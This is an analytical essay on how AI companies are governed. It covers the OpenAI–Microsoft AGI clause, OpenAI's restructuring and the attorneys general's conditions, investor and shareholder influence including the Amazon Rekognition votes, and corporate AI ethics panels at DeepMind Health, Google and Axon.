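OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which leaves much open to dispute. In 2023 OpenAI said that the six directors of its nonprofit would decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft's licences would not cover the resulting system, VentureBeat reported.

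Both companies gained something by leaving the test for AGI vague. OpenAI could tell recruits and the public that no corporation would own AGI, and its board could threaten to cut Microsoft off from future models by a simple vote. Microsoft got rights to everything short of AGI, which its executives had seen no sign of, and it could still dispute a declaration that AGI had been reached. A precise test would have forced one side to give way, because a low threshold might have ended Microsoft's rights just as they became valuable, and a very high one would have made OpenAI's promise mean little.

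OpenAI and Microsoft privately agreed on a number in 2023. AGI would exist only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The Information reported this in December 2024, and *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) presents it alongside OpenAI's public statements. Under this definition, Microsoft could not lose its licence until OpenAI could pay it in full. The test had also lost most of its connection with safety, since a dangerous system might earn nothing and a company might make $100 billion by selling advertisements.

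According to *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026), Musk's lawyer Molo said at the trial that the 2023 deal had extended Microsoft's access to include AGI. His claim conflicts with what OpenAI was saying in 2023. It is also hard to reconcile with the next agreement, from October 2025, in which Microsoft's rights "now" included models built after AGI, which suggests they had not before.

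Under that agreement, OpenAI's board no longer had the final say on whether the company had reached AGI. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify it, and Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032 whatever the panel found, according to OpenAI (2025). A finding of AGI would still have ended OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft and Microsoft's access to confidential research methods.

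By then the two companies' interests were diverging. OpenAI arranged to buy Amazon's chips, and Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the arrangement but did not sue, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). On April 27th, 2026, as the trial with Musk was beginning, OpenAI and Microsoft changed their terms again. Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud company. OpenAI will keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", in the words of OpenAI (2026). Willison and The Decoder both took this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied.

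The new agreement caps the total revenue OpenAI must share with Microsoft, reportedly at $38 billion. Whatever Microsoft does not collect stays with OpenAI and benefits all its shareholders, whereas the 2019 design would have sent the excess to the nonprofit.

### Why OpenAI gave up the cap

OpenAI announced in December 2024 that it would unwind the capped-profit structure. Its lawyers made the case to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, the following May, in OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). The argument runs as follows:

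1. Progress towards AGI depends on computing power, and the need for it grows enormously. GPT-3, released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much as GPT-1 had two years earlier.
2. Only investors can supply that much money.
3. Investors and employees prefer ordinary shares, which competitors can offer them. Many potential investors had declined to put money into OpenAI because of its structure, and those who did invest had made it a condition that the structure would soon change.
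4. If OpenAI falls behind, companies with no charitable mission will build AGI.

The third step is doubtful. The journalist Garrison Lovely, who obtained the letter, points out in *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* that Bloomberg had described OpenAI's October 2024 funding round as oversubscribed. Both statements can be true if some investors refused while others offered more than OpenAI would take, but in that case the refusals did OpenAI little harm. Microsoft had also invested $13 billion under a cap when OpenAI was a much riskier investment.

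The conditions investors set are better evidence of what they wanted. The Japanese investor SoftBank could withdraw $10 billion of its $30 billion investment if OpenAI did not restructure. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped a plan to end the nonprofit's control but still intended to abolish the profit caps, and SoftBank's finance chief said that from its point of view "nothing has really changed". SoftBank apparently cared more about getting ordinary shares than about who appointed the directors.

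This suggests why a profit cap is hard to keep. A company that must raise money every year or two has to renegotiate its terms each time with investors who can refuse. The public would benefit from the cap but puts in no money. OpenAI's directors could have held to the cap on the public's behalf, but they would have risked losing the investment, and they believed that OpenAI had to stay among the leading AI developers to do any good. OpenAI had also warned in 2019 that it might alter the structure as the world changed.

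To convert capped claims into shares, the two sides had to agree on what OpenAI was worth. Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, valued it at $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, working for OpenAI, valued it at $353 billion. Microsoft had reason to prefer a lower valuation because its claim was a fixed sum. A claim of $92 billion is about half of a company worth $177 billion but about a quarter of one worth $353 billion. The two sides agreed on a 32.5% stake for Microsoft, which new investment had diluted to 27% by the time the deal closed on October 28th, 2025. That stake was worth about $135 billion, well above the old target.

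### What the nonprofit got in exchange

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake, worth about $130 billion, in the new public benefit corporation. It also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI tells people who regret the loss of the cap that the Foundation is now one of the richest charities in the world and will grow with the company.

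Whether this was a good exchange depends on how much money OpenAI makes. According to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, OpenAI would have had to pay out $275 billion under the 2023 terms to meet everyone's targets. The nonprofit's target was $6.08 billion, or 2.2% of that, but it would also have received everything left after those targets were met. The table compares those terms with 26% of the shares, assuming that OpenAI would have repaid everyone at the same pace. The third column shows the effect of about four years of 20% increases, if they applied to every target.

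| Total paid out | Nonprofit's part, 2023 targets | Nonprofit's part, targets doubled | 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $275 billion | $6 billion | $6 billion | $72 billion |
| $500 billion | $231 billion | $11 billion | $130 billion |
| $1,000 billion | $731 billion | $462 billion | $260 billion |

The old terms become better for the nonprofit once OpenAI has paid out about $363 billion, or $727 billion if the targets have doubled. The real thresholds were probably higher, because people who invested after 2023 also had claims. The nonprofit's shares are also worth something today, while it might never have received the leftover profits.

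The Foundation gave up most of an enormous fortune it might have received in exchange for a good part of a more ordinary one. That makes sense for a charity that wants to fund medical research, but it poorly serves the purpose OpenAI gave in 2019, when it expected success to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and wanted most of that value to benefit everyone. If OpenAI builds AGI and earns trillions from it, other shareholders will now get roughly three quarters of that value, less whatever the warrant returns to the Foundation.

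### The conditions set by California and Delaware

The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, could have gone to court to stop the restructuring. Neither insisted on keeping the cap. They bargained over control and safety instead, and the main terms appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025):

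- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission and may not weigh shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow.
- The committee's chair, Jeremy Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not be a director of the company.
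- California gets 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control or of the company's mission.

The third condition is close to the "second key" that Altman proposed in 2015, but has stronger protections. California's agreement requires a contract giving the committee an effective right of approval. The agreement also names a court to hear disputes and can end only if both sides consent in writing. The second condition frees directors from balancing the mission against profit on questions of safety, but they must still balance the two when deciding on prices or on who shares in the wealth from AGI. Lovely had warned in May that nobody had found a case in which a Delaware public benefit corporation was held liable for neglecting its purpose.

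Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the Foundation's control "illusory", because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025)). The directors did try in 2023, when they dismissed Altman, but he returned, so the episode on balance supports Weissman's point.

The two boards also have nearly the same members. Kolter sits only on the Foundation's board, and both states required a second director to do the same within a year. In November 2026, after the deadline, OpenAI's *Our structure* still said this would happen, although OpenAI had added the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to the list of directors. The sentence may have been out of date.

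OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Buyers of its ordinary shares won't be able to choose its directors while the Foundation holds a special class of stock, Class N. California's agreement lets the Foundation's board decide when, "if ever", to give up that stock.

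## What investors, donors and shareholders asked for

Microsoft got its veto at OpenAI by supplying most of the capital. Most people who have tried to influence an AI developer with money had much less to offer. Some bought a stake in a private company, which may bring a board seat, and any influence it gives them lasts until they sell. Some gave a grant in return for a role in the organisation, and could refuse to give another if they disliked the results. Others owned shares in a public company and put proposals to a vote at its annual meeting.

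### Private stakes in DeepMind

Peter Thiel, who supplied most of DeepMind's first £2 million, was hoping for faster progress. According to the *Book review* of Mallaby's history, he was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because AGI was such an unfashionable bet. By late 2012 he thought DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream, and put in no more. Nobody reports that he asked for limits on what it could build. His refusal may still have affected its governance more than anything the other early investors did, because the reviewer says that a shortage of funding led to the sale to Google. (Hodson, who thought DeepMind had plenty of cash, would disagree.)

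Jaan Tallinn, who made his fortune from Skype, invested because he was afraid of AI. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023) reports that he put more than $100 million into over 100 start-ups and described the strategy as an attempt to "displace money that doesn't care". A worried investor does displace a less worried one if the laboratory is raising a fixed sum, but if the laboratory raises more money as a result, the investment funds faster progress.

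Accounts conflict on how Tallinn came to hold these views and whether he funded OpenAI. Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, writes that investing in DeepMind first raised Tallinn's concern, and that he was an early backer of OpenAI. Semafor traces his concern to a four-hour conversation in March 2009 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, and says he offered to fund OpenAI's safety research but never put money in. Semafor's version is more specific, and it explains why he wanted to invest in DeepMind, which did not exist until 2010.

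Tallinn's fund skipped DeepMind's first funding round, joined two later ones and ended up with about 1% of the company. He also sat on the board. *Jaan Tallinn*, a conference biography from SCAI, calls him an "investor director". As a director, he could see the company's plans and argue with its founders, which is far more access than a 1% stake would normally bring.

Musk mainly wanted to monitor AI development. In June 2014 he told CNBC that he had not invested in DeepMind and another AI company, Vicarious, for the return. "I like to just keep an eye on what's going on," he said, according to Weiss (2014), in *Elon Musk*. This is plausible, since his $5 million stake in DeepMind was small relative to his wealth. But if his boasting about the stake helped interest Larry Page in DeepMind, an investment he made to monitor the danger also helped bring the company under the owner he least wanted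 it to have.

Once Google had bought all the shares, the former investors had no votes and no right to information. Even Tallinn, the investor who cared about oversight, had not known the details of the ethics board talks. Musk attended the board's one known meeting as a guest, and being a former shareholder gave him no right to attend another. DeepMind and its founders made the oversight agreement with Google, and there is no report that any investor could enforce it.

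Hodson puts the return for Thiel and the other early investors at 5,000%, or about 51 times what they had put in. If that applied to all of Thiel's £1.4 million, he received roughly £71 million. OpenAI later capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, which would not have reduced this amount.

### Open Philanthropy's seat at OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) stressed that the grant was not an investment and brought no equity. Unlike a director who represents shareholders, Karnofsky therefore had no financial stake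 in OpenAI's growth through the grant.

OpenAI had asked for money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy came back with this larger proposal. Its reasoning ran roughly as follows:

1. If transformative AI arrives within 20 years, a few laboratories at the front of the field will have far more influence over the outcome than groups that only study the risks.
2. OpenAI and DeepMind are the two that best fit this description.
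3. A partner inside such a laboratory can encourage safety research, make the subject respectable and react to events that nobody can predict now.
4. OpenAI shares Open Philanthropy's values but starts from different assumptions, so the two can usefully argue.

Open Philanthropy differed with OpenAI over openness because it thought that spreading AI widely might be dangerous. It was reassured when OpenAI said it expected to keep some technologies private for safety. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and press for research on alignment, or how to make AI systems do what people intend.

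Open Philanthropy wrote that the second step rested largely on the views of its technical advisers, two of whom, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were researchers at OpenAI. Both lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all of this, and OpenAI was one of the leading laboratories. Even so, a donor that wants to act as a check on an organisation should probably not rely on that organisation's staff to judge it.

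The best-known criticism came from the blogger Benjamin Ross Hoffman (not Reid Hoffman, who helped fund OpenAI). Some people had called Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board cheap, because its $30 million grant was only 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) replied that if OpenAI didn't need the money, it must have been getting something else, most obviously an endorsement. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He worried that a year later, donors would take the grant as a sign that experts on AI risk approved of OpenAI.

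Readers objected in the comments that OpenAI already had famous founders and all the talent it wanted, and that pledges were not the same as money it already had. Hoffman replied to the second objection that if $30 million was a lot to OpenAI, the grant would help expand an organisation he thought was making AI more dangerous. If it was not a lot, the endorsement was what OpenAI really gained from the grant.

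The readers were right about the money. Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year was half of what Musk had been giving before he began withholding his donations in 2017, so the 3% figure understates its importance. This supports the first half of Hoffman's dilemma. Defenders of the grant have replied that OpenAI would otherwise have gone to investors sooner, so the money may have delayed the for-profit company instead of speeding up the research. Neither side can prove what would have happened without the grant.

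It is also hard to say what Karnofsky achieved, because board discussions are confidential. Open Philanthropy had promised to ask whether the partnership produced "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". During the three years of the grant, OpenAI created its capped-profit company and took Microsoft's first $1 billion. After that, another $10 million a year could hardly have given a donor as much influence as before. Open Philanthropy had deliberately avoided supplying too much of OpenAI's budget, partly so as not to be held responsible for everything OpenAI did, which was prudent but also meant that OpenAI could manage without its money.

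### The Amazon votes on facial recognition

Shareholders of a public company have less access than a director but can make their requests in public. In 2019 two groups of Amazon shareholders filed proposals about Rekognition, a service that compares faces in photographs and video. Amazon tried to keep both off the ballot. CNN (2019) reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, told Amazon to allow a vote. It also reported that such resolutions do not bind companies even when they pass.

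In one proposal, shareholders asked Amazon's board to prohibit sales of facial recognition to government agencies unless the board concluded from independent evidence that the technology did not contribute to violations of civil and human rights. Supporters included several orders of Catholic nuns and Azzad Asset Management, according to the Tri-State Coalition for Responsible Investment's *Shareholder Rebuttal to Amazon.com, Inc* (2019). In the other proposal, shareholders asked only for an independent study of the risks and a report by September. Both proposals would have left the final decision on sales to Amazon's directors.

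The two groups gave similar reasons. Police in Florida and Oregon had tried Rekognition. In a test by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the software had wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with people who had been arrested. About 450 Amazon employees had asked the company to stop selling it to governments. When a reporter asked Teresa Carlson, a senior executive, about Amazon's red lines on defence work, she answered, "We have not drawn any lines there."

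Amazon's board recommended voting against both. It argued that nobody should ban a technology because people might misuse it, and that Amazon's terms of use already forbade illegal or harmful uses. Rekognition runs on Amazon's servers, so the company could cut off a customer who broke the rules. In more than two years it had received no report of the kind of harm the shareholders described. Its own test on a million faces had produced no false matches at a 99% confidence level. The board added that a study of whether Rekognition "may" threaten privacy set a standard that "no technology, from automobiles to television, could satisfy".

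The point about cutting off customers who abuse Rekognition is a good one, but it depends on somebody noticing the abuse. Someone the police wrongly stop may never learn that Rekognition suggested the match, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that nobody was harmed. Amazon's accuracy test also doesn't contradict the ACLU's, because the ACLU used the default settings and Amazon let customers choose their own confidence level.

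The ban received 2.42% of the vote and the study 27.55%, according to GeekWire, which, like Amazon, counted abstentions as votes against. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, controlled about 16% of the shares, but both proposals would have failed without his votes. Excluding his shares and the abstentions would raise support to roughly 37% for the study and about 3% for the ban. The two proposals presented much the same evidence, but the request for information from management received about eleven times as much support as the restriction on whom the company could sell to.

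Later requests won more support, but none passed. A similar proposal received 31.9% of the vote in 2020, according to Open MIC's *Amazon Rekognition Resolution 2021* (2021), and SOC Investment Group put support among outside shareholders that year at about 40%. The Investor Alliance for Human Rights (2023) reports 40.69% support in 2022, and ICCR (2024), a coalition of mostly religious investors, reports 37.40% in 2023.

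In June 2020, amid the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon began a one-year pause on police use of Rekognition. Amazon said the pause might give Congress time to pass suitable rules, and its announcement did not mention shareholders. In May 2021 the company extended the pause "until further notice" (Dastin, 2021). The ACLU (2021) said police use posed the same threats as it had a year earlier.

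The timing suggests that the protests mattered much more than the votes. Shareholders had been asking for two years, but Amazon acted within weeks of Floyd's death. The proposals may have helped by making the company defend its sales in writing each spring, so executives already knew the arguments when they needed a response. Shareholders still got less than the ban proposed in 2019 would have given them. The moratorium covered the police, and in 2024 ICCR was still complaining that nobody knew whether it extended to other government agencies.

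Shareholders have also had trouble getting proposals onto the ballot. Before Amazon's May 2026 meeting, a group of investors protested that the company had left out certain shareholder proposals. They blamed the three long-serving directors on its nominating committee, one of whom had been on the board since 1997, according to PRI's *Amazon Vote on Directors (Patricia Stonesifer)* (2026). Voting against a director is the natural next step for shareholders who can't vote on a proposal, though it is an imprecise way to object to one product.

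### How founders outvote everyone else

Amazon's shareholders could in principle have outvoted Bezos, but those at Alphabet and Meta can't outvote the founders, whose special shares carry ten votes each, compared with one for ordinary voting shares.

Suppose a company has 100 shares and its founder, like Bezos, holds 16. The founder votes against a proposal for an independent review of the company's AI. All the other shares are voted too, and 70% of them support the proposal.

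| | One vote per share | Ten votes per founder's share |
|---|---|---|
| Founder's votes against | 16 | 160 |
| Outside votes against | 25.2 | 25.2 |
| Outside votes for | 58.8 | 58.8 |
| Support for the review | 58.8% | 24.1% |

The proposal passes comfortably if all shares have equal votes, but fails by three to one if the founder's shares have ten votes each. Even if every outside shareholder supported it, it would then get only 34% of the vote. In general, a founder who owns a fraction *f* of the company has a majority when 10*f* is greater than 1 − *f*, so any stake above one eleventh, or about 9%, is enough. Anthropic's founders get the same protection from their special share.

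This makes published results misleading. At a company where the founder holds extra votes, "24% support" means that most of the other owners disagreed with the founder, even though it sounds like a decisive defeat. The founder may still be right. Extra votes can protect a careful founder from investors who want quick profits, which is one reason to give them to the founders of an AI company, but they protect a reckless founder equally well.

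### Whether investors restrain AI companies

The argument for relying on investors to check a company is that they can lose money when it does harm. The nuns and fund managers who held Amazon shares argued partly on this ground, warning that Rekognition could damage the company's reputation and drive away staff. The argument works when the harm also hurts the company, through lawsuits, lost customers or resignations.

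Relying on investors to restrain a company works badly when strangers bear the harm. Someone who owns 1% of a company receives 1% of the extra profit from a risky product. If the product leads to a wrongful arrest and the victim never finds out why, the shareholder loses nothing. A catastrophe would hurt shareholders too, but each would bear only a tiny part of the damage while still collecting a share of the profits from taking the risk. Investors who think mainly about returns will therefore accept more danger than the public would. SoftBank made part of its investment in OpenAI conditional on a restructuring that abolished the profit cap, and it is a clearer guide than Jaan Tallinn to what large investors ask for.

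Even investors who care about safety have few ways to act on it. Selling in protest passes their shares to someone who may care less, the opposite of Tallinn's strategy. Investors who stay have to persuade people who can usually raise money elsewhere.

Tallinn has tried to influence AI laboratories as an investor for longer than almost anyone, and he told Semafor that "Plan A failed." He led Anthropic's $124 million first round in 2021, though he worried that another laboratory would speed up the race. He argued that a board seat should go to Luke Muehlhauser, a safety specialist at Open Philanthropy, instead of taking one himself. He considered Anthropic much more careful than its rivals and credited it with holding back its chatbot, Claude, to deal with safety concerns. Yet when the Future of Life Institute, which he had co-founded, called for a six-month pause in 2023, neither Anthropic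 nor the other laboratories he had funded signed. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the company's policy was not to sign petitions. By then Google had invested $300 million in Anthropic, more than twice the total of the round Tallinn had led. Tallinn wanted governments to limit the computing power that anyone could use to train a new model.

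## Advisers without a veto: ethics panels at Google, DeepMind Health, Axon and Microsoft

Amazon's shareholders could make the company defend its sales in writing each spring, but they never saw how it worked internally. By contrast, companies invited ethics panel members in and sometimes shared a good deal of information with them, but did not have to act on their advice.

An advisory panel has no veto, unlike the Ethics Board in DeepMind's contract with Google. It usually also has no legal right to information, no budget of its own and no guarantee that the company won't dissolve it. A company can grant some of these voluntarily, and four panels of the late 2010s differed mainly in how much their companies granted.

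DeepMind Health, which worked with British hospitals, had a panel of independent reviewers. Google appointed an external council in 2019. Axon, the American company that makes Tasers and most police body cameras, had an ethics board. Microsoft had Aether, a committee of its own employees.

| | DeepMind Health's reviewers | Google's council | Axon's board | Microsoft's Aether |
|---|---|---|---|---|
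| Mandate | Scrutinise all the unit's work | Discuss hard cases in AI | Advise on police technology | Advise senior leaders on AI |
| Members | Outsiders approved by DeepMind | Outsiders picked by Google | Outsiders picked by Axon | Employees |
| Access | Everything but patients' records | Never used | Plans Axon brought to them | What employees could see |
| Publication | Anything, plus an annual report | A planned summary | Reports and statements | Left to Microsoft |
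| Who could close it | DeepMind and its owner | Google | Axon | Microsoft |

### DeepMind Health's reviewers

DeepMind began working with the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals, in July 2015 and founded its health unit in February 2016. The unit's main product was Streams, a phone app that warned doctors and nurses when a patient's blood tests suggested acute kidney injury, which can do a lot of damage before it causes symptoms. Streams used a standard National Health Service formula, not AI. But it needed patients' records, and many people disliked a Google-owned company having them.

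DeepMind announced its health unit together with a panel of nine unpaid reviewers. In the first annual report of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017), Mustafa Suleyman wrote that he had not known any of them before their appointment, and had looked for people "who could be angry and critical". He thought the company needed people to yell at it. DeepMind's lawyers took some persuading, but the reviewers signed no secrecy agreement and could talk to the press whenever they liked. They had £50,000 a year to spend on a secretariat and on experts of their choice. Their only duty was to publish an annual report. Suleyman and King (2017) noted in *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health* that Suleyman had written his welcome before reading what the reviewers said.

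The reviewers used this freedom to hire a security firm, which examined everything from the app's code to the locks on the data centre. They then published the firm's findings, including a handful of minor weaknesses. Their chair, the former MP Julian Huppert, asked Microsoft's health business whether it would allow the same. He recalls in *A New model for oversight of technology companies?* being told there was no need, because Microsoft knew its software was secure.

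The panel's hardest question in its first year was whether DeepMind had broken the law. The Royal Free hospitals had given DeepMind the records of 1.6 million patients without the patients' consent. In July 2017, just before the panel published its findings, Britain's data regulator ruled that the hospitals had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act. The panel had paid for its own legal opinion, which concluded that DeepMind had only processed data on the hospitals' behalf and had not broken the law.

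Journalists were unimpressed. IT Pro's *Review agrees that DeepMind-NHS deal "lacked clarity"* contrasted the panel's mild conclusion with the regulator's finding that the original deal was illegal. Quartz wrote that DeepMind itself had handled the data unlawfully, and that the reviewers did not seem entirely sure how the company used AI on health data, despite their special access. The panel's legal conclusion was compatible with the regulator's, since the regulator ruled against the hospitals and not DeepMind. But reviewers who clear the company that pays for their work need to appear to know the facts thoroughly, and these reviewers apparently did not at their press briefing.

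Others admired the arrangement, including Hetan Shah, then head of the Royal Statistical Society, who told the Science Media Centre that companies working with sensitive data should follow DeepMind's example.

The second report, from June 2018, was more pointed. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) wanted to know how the unit would make money and what would happen if Alphabet overruled it. DeepMind Health had promised to do more than the law required, and the reviewers asked whether a new chief executive or an instruction from the owner could end all that. They recommended three things:

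- The unit should be open about its business model.
- It should specify how it would work with the rest of Alphabet and what data it could ever transfer.
- It should find ways to make its public commitments reliable, even where they were not legally binding, if its leaders changed or its owners decided otherwise.

The reviewers also questioned a promise on DeepMind Health's website that data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services", because the unit's breast-cancer project was going to use a Google cloud service. They had no objection to the service, which they thought very secure, but they wanted DeepMind to explain in simple language what "connected" meant.

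The same report also disclosed limits on the panel's independence. The chair and a DeepMind representative would nominate new reviewers, but DeepMind's head of applied AI would make the final decision. Suleyman held that post, and the panel examined his work. Reviewers would now receive £6,157 a year and would give DeepMind at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report. DeepMind still had no say over what they wrote.

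Dominic King, who led the unit, welcomed the reviewers' "robust challenges" (King (2018), in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*). Five months later, on November 13th, DeepMind announced that Google would take over the health unit and that the panel would not move with it, according to Research Professional News. DeepMind said a panel focused on Britain was "unlikely to be the right structure" for an international business, as Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App* reported.

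That explanation would have been a good reason to add foreign members but was a poor reason to stop reviewing the British work, since all the hospitals named in the June report as using or adopting Streams were in England. The reviewers had asked whether DeepMind's voluntary commitments would hold if its owner decided otherwise, and the commitment to have reviewers was not kept. Huppert writes that neither Google Health nor the research that stayed with DeepMind used an equivalent approach afterwards.

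Huppert called the results "a mixed bag". He thinks the panel improved how the unit worked, especially its dealings with patients and its clinical evidence, but did not have time to show the public that the unit deserved trust. He also found that the reviewers' freedom to publish limited what they could learn. They could look at almost anything inside the unit, but because they had signed no secrecy agreements, they could not be told about plans at Alphabet, which was able to close the unit.

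### Brin's objection

Sergey Brin had drawn his own lesson from the health panel. According to Mallaby, he objected that outsiders on such bodies serve their own reputations. The argument can be filled out like this:

1. People doubt the independence of a reviewer who praises the company that appointed them.
2. Criticism therefore helps a reviewer's reputation, whether or not the company deserves it.
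3. If the criticism is unfair, the company pays for it and the reviewer does not.
4. So a company that lets outsiders in should expect more criticism than it has earned.

Mallaby sides with Google here. The obvious reply is that a panel that only praises is worthless, but so is one that only condemns. Suppose half of all health-technology companies behave well, and careful reviewers find serious fault with 90% of the bad ones and 30% of the good ones. A clean report from them then raises the chance that a company is good from 50% to about 88%. If the reviewers praise every company, or condemn every company, their report leaves that chance at 50%. Brin was describing a panel that condemns every company, and the question is whether the health reviewers behaved like that.

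DeepMind Health's reviewers mostly didn't use their role to make a name for themselves. In 2018 they wrote that the company had transformed its work with the public, set a high standard in making Streams easy to use correctly, and needed no second security audit. Reviewers seeking attention would be unlikely to have cleared DeepMind of breaking the law the same week the regulator's ruling was in the news. Some of their complaints were also too minor to attract much notice. One was that DeepMind paid its patient volunteers in Marks & Spencer vouchers instead of cash, which was hardest on the poorest.

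Brin had a better point about the harm to the company. Huppert himself complains that journalists overemphasised the panel's criticisms and took them for "the hints of a bigger iceberg underneath", because they were used to sanitised company reports. A company can therefore suffer for its candour even if its reviewers are fair. The first reviewers were also unpaid, so they had little to gain from the job except reputation.

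Still, the real alternative to an outside adviser is an employee, not the imaginary disinterested adviser Brin used for comparison. Employees have a salary, often own shares, and may hope for promotion by the people whose project is under review. A company that hears only from employees replaces the outsiders' bias with one that is harder for the public to see.

### Nine days at Google

On March 26th, 2019, four months after DeepMind announced the end of the health panel, Kent Walker, Google's chief legal officer, introduced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council at a conference in San Francisco. It would consider difficult questions such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning. Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) listed eight members, who would meet four times that year, and promised a report summarising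 their discussions. Suleyman, who had helped to set up the council, later remembered nine members. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an “AI council” to head off controversy* (2019), Walker said the council could not veto projects but that its reports "will help keep us honest".

The members included Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Oxford; William Burns, a retired American diplomat; and Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at the University of Bath. Two others drew immediate criticism. Dyan Gibbens ran a drone company, and Google's staff had recently revolted against its work on military drone footage. Kay Coles James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and had opposed a bill to ban discrimination based on sexual orientation and gender identity.

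Within days Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher at Carnegie Mellon, declined his seat, saying only that he didn't think it was "the right forum". On April 1st a group of Google employees published an open letter calling for James's removal (Kowitt, 2019, *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with ‘Anti-LGBTQ’ Views Off A.I. Council*). Nearly 2,500 employees and more than 300 outsiders signed it (Common Dreams, 2019). On April 4th Google closed the whole council, writing that the council could not work as intended "in the current environment". Mallaby writes that several people declined to join, but Bloomberg's *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry* reported that one did.

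Besides objecting to James's opinions, the employees wrote that the harms of AI "are not evenly distributed" and tend to follow older patterns of discrimination, so people from vulnerable groups should be at the centre of decisions about AI. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James* reprints the passage. The employees also accused Google of valuing "proximity to power" over the wellbeing of the people most at risk.

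James gave a different view in *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible* (2019). She described incivility as an illness in American life.

Bryson, who calls herself a liberal, defended both the council and James's place on it. Google had told her it wanted people from a broad range of backgrounds who knew things its staff did not, would say what they thought, and could discuss issues with others and change their minds. Bryson (2019) writes in *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC* that the members were to spend a full day of their first meeting testing a draft policy on face recognition. The people she spoke to at Google seemed "profoundly disturbed" by what the technology could do. She believed that everyone would be less safe without that meeting, including the groups the critics claimed to be defending when they attacked the council.

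She may be right that the members would have improved the policy. But she also stresses that Google never meant to give the council executive control, which makes the employees' anger easier to understand. If a council can decide nothing and meets four times a year, much of what a member gains from a seat is Google's public endorsement. Employees who thought James's views were dangerous had good reason to object to that endorsement, even if she would have had little influence on face recognition.

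The way Google assembled the council added to its problems. Bryson recalls that an email "finally revealed" the other members' names, and that she put off looking them up until just before the meeting. Ellen Pao, an investor who founded a diversity group, was among the experts asked what had gone wrong for MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*. She called it a huge mistake not to tell the whole group who they would be working with.

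Several of them thought the council would have been weak regardless of who sat on it. Irina Raicu of Santa Clara University doubted that four meetings a year could change a product's course. Sam Gregory of Witness, a human-rights group, wanted a body with authority to reject projects. Meg Leta Jones of Georgetown University said that ethics boards are "nobody's day job". Patrick Lin, who had wanted DeepMind's board only to point out problems, complained that Google's council had just one philosopher, and compared this to a law panel with a single lawyer.

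Boing Boing's *Googler uprising leads to shut down of AI ethics committee* (2019) quotes Kelsey Piper, the Vox journalist who broke the news of the closure, proposing that a better board should publish specific recommendations and that Google should say whether it had followed them and why. Google had promised only a summary of discussions. Under Piper's proposal, the board would still have no veto, but executives who ignored its advice would have to do so publicly.

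The employees had asked Google to remove one member. By closing the council, which it had no obligation to keep, Google avoided both dismissing a prominent conservative and defying its staff. Os Keyes, then a doctoral student at the University of Washington, concluded that "direct organizing works". The 2,500 employees did have more influence over the council in four days than the council ever had over Google. But a panel earns no money, so stopping one is much easier than stopping a product.

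### Advice that Axon took, and advice it did not

Axon's board lasted longer and had one clear success. Axon set it up in 2018 with outside members, including academics and people with experience of policing, and the Policing Project at New York University's law school helped run it. In its first report, in June 2019, the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras. The members thought the technology was not yet reliable enough to be ethically justified, and were especially worried that it performed worse on some groups. Axon agreed not to sell body cameras with face recognition for the time being.

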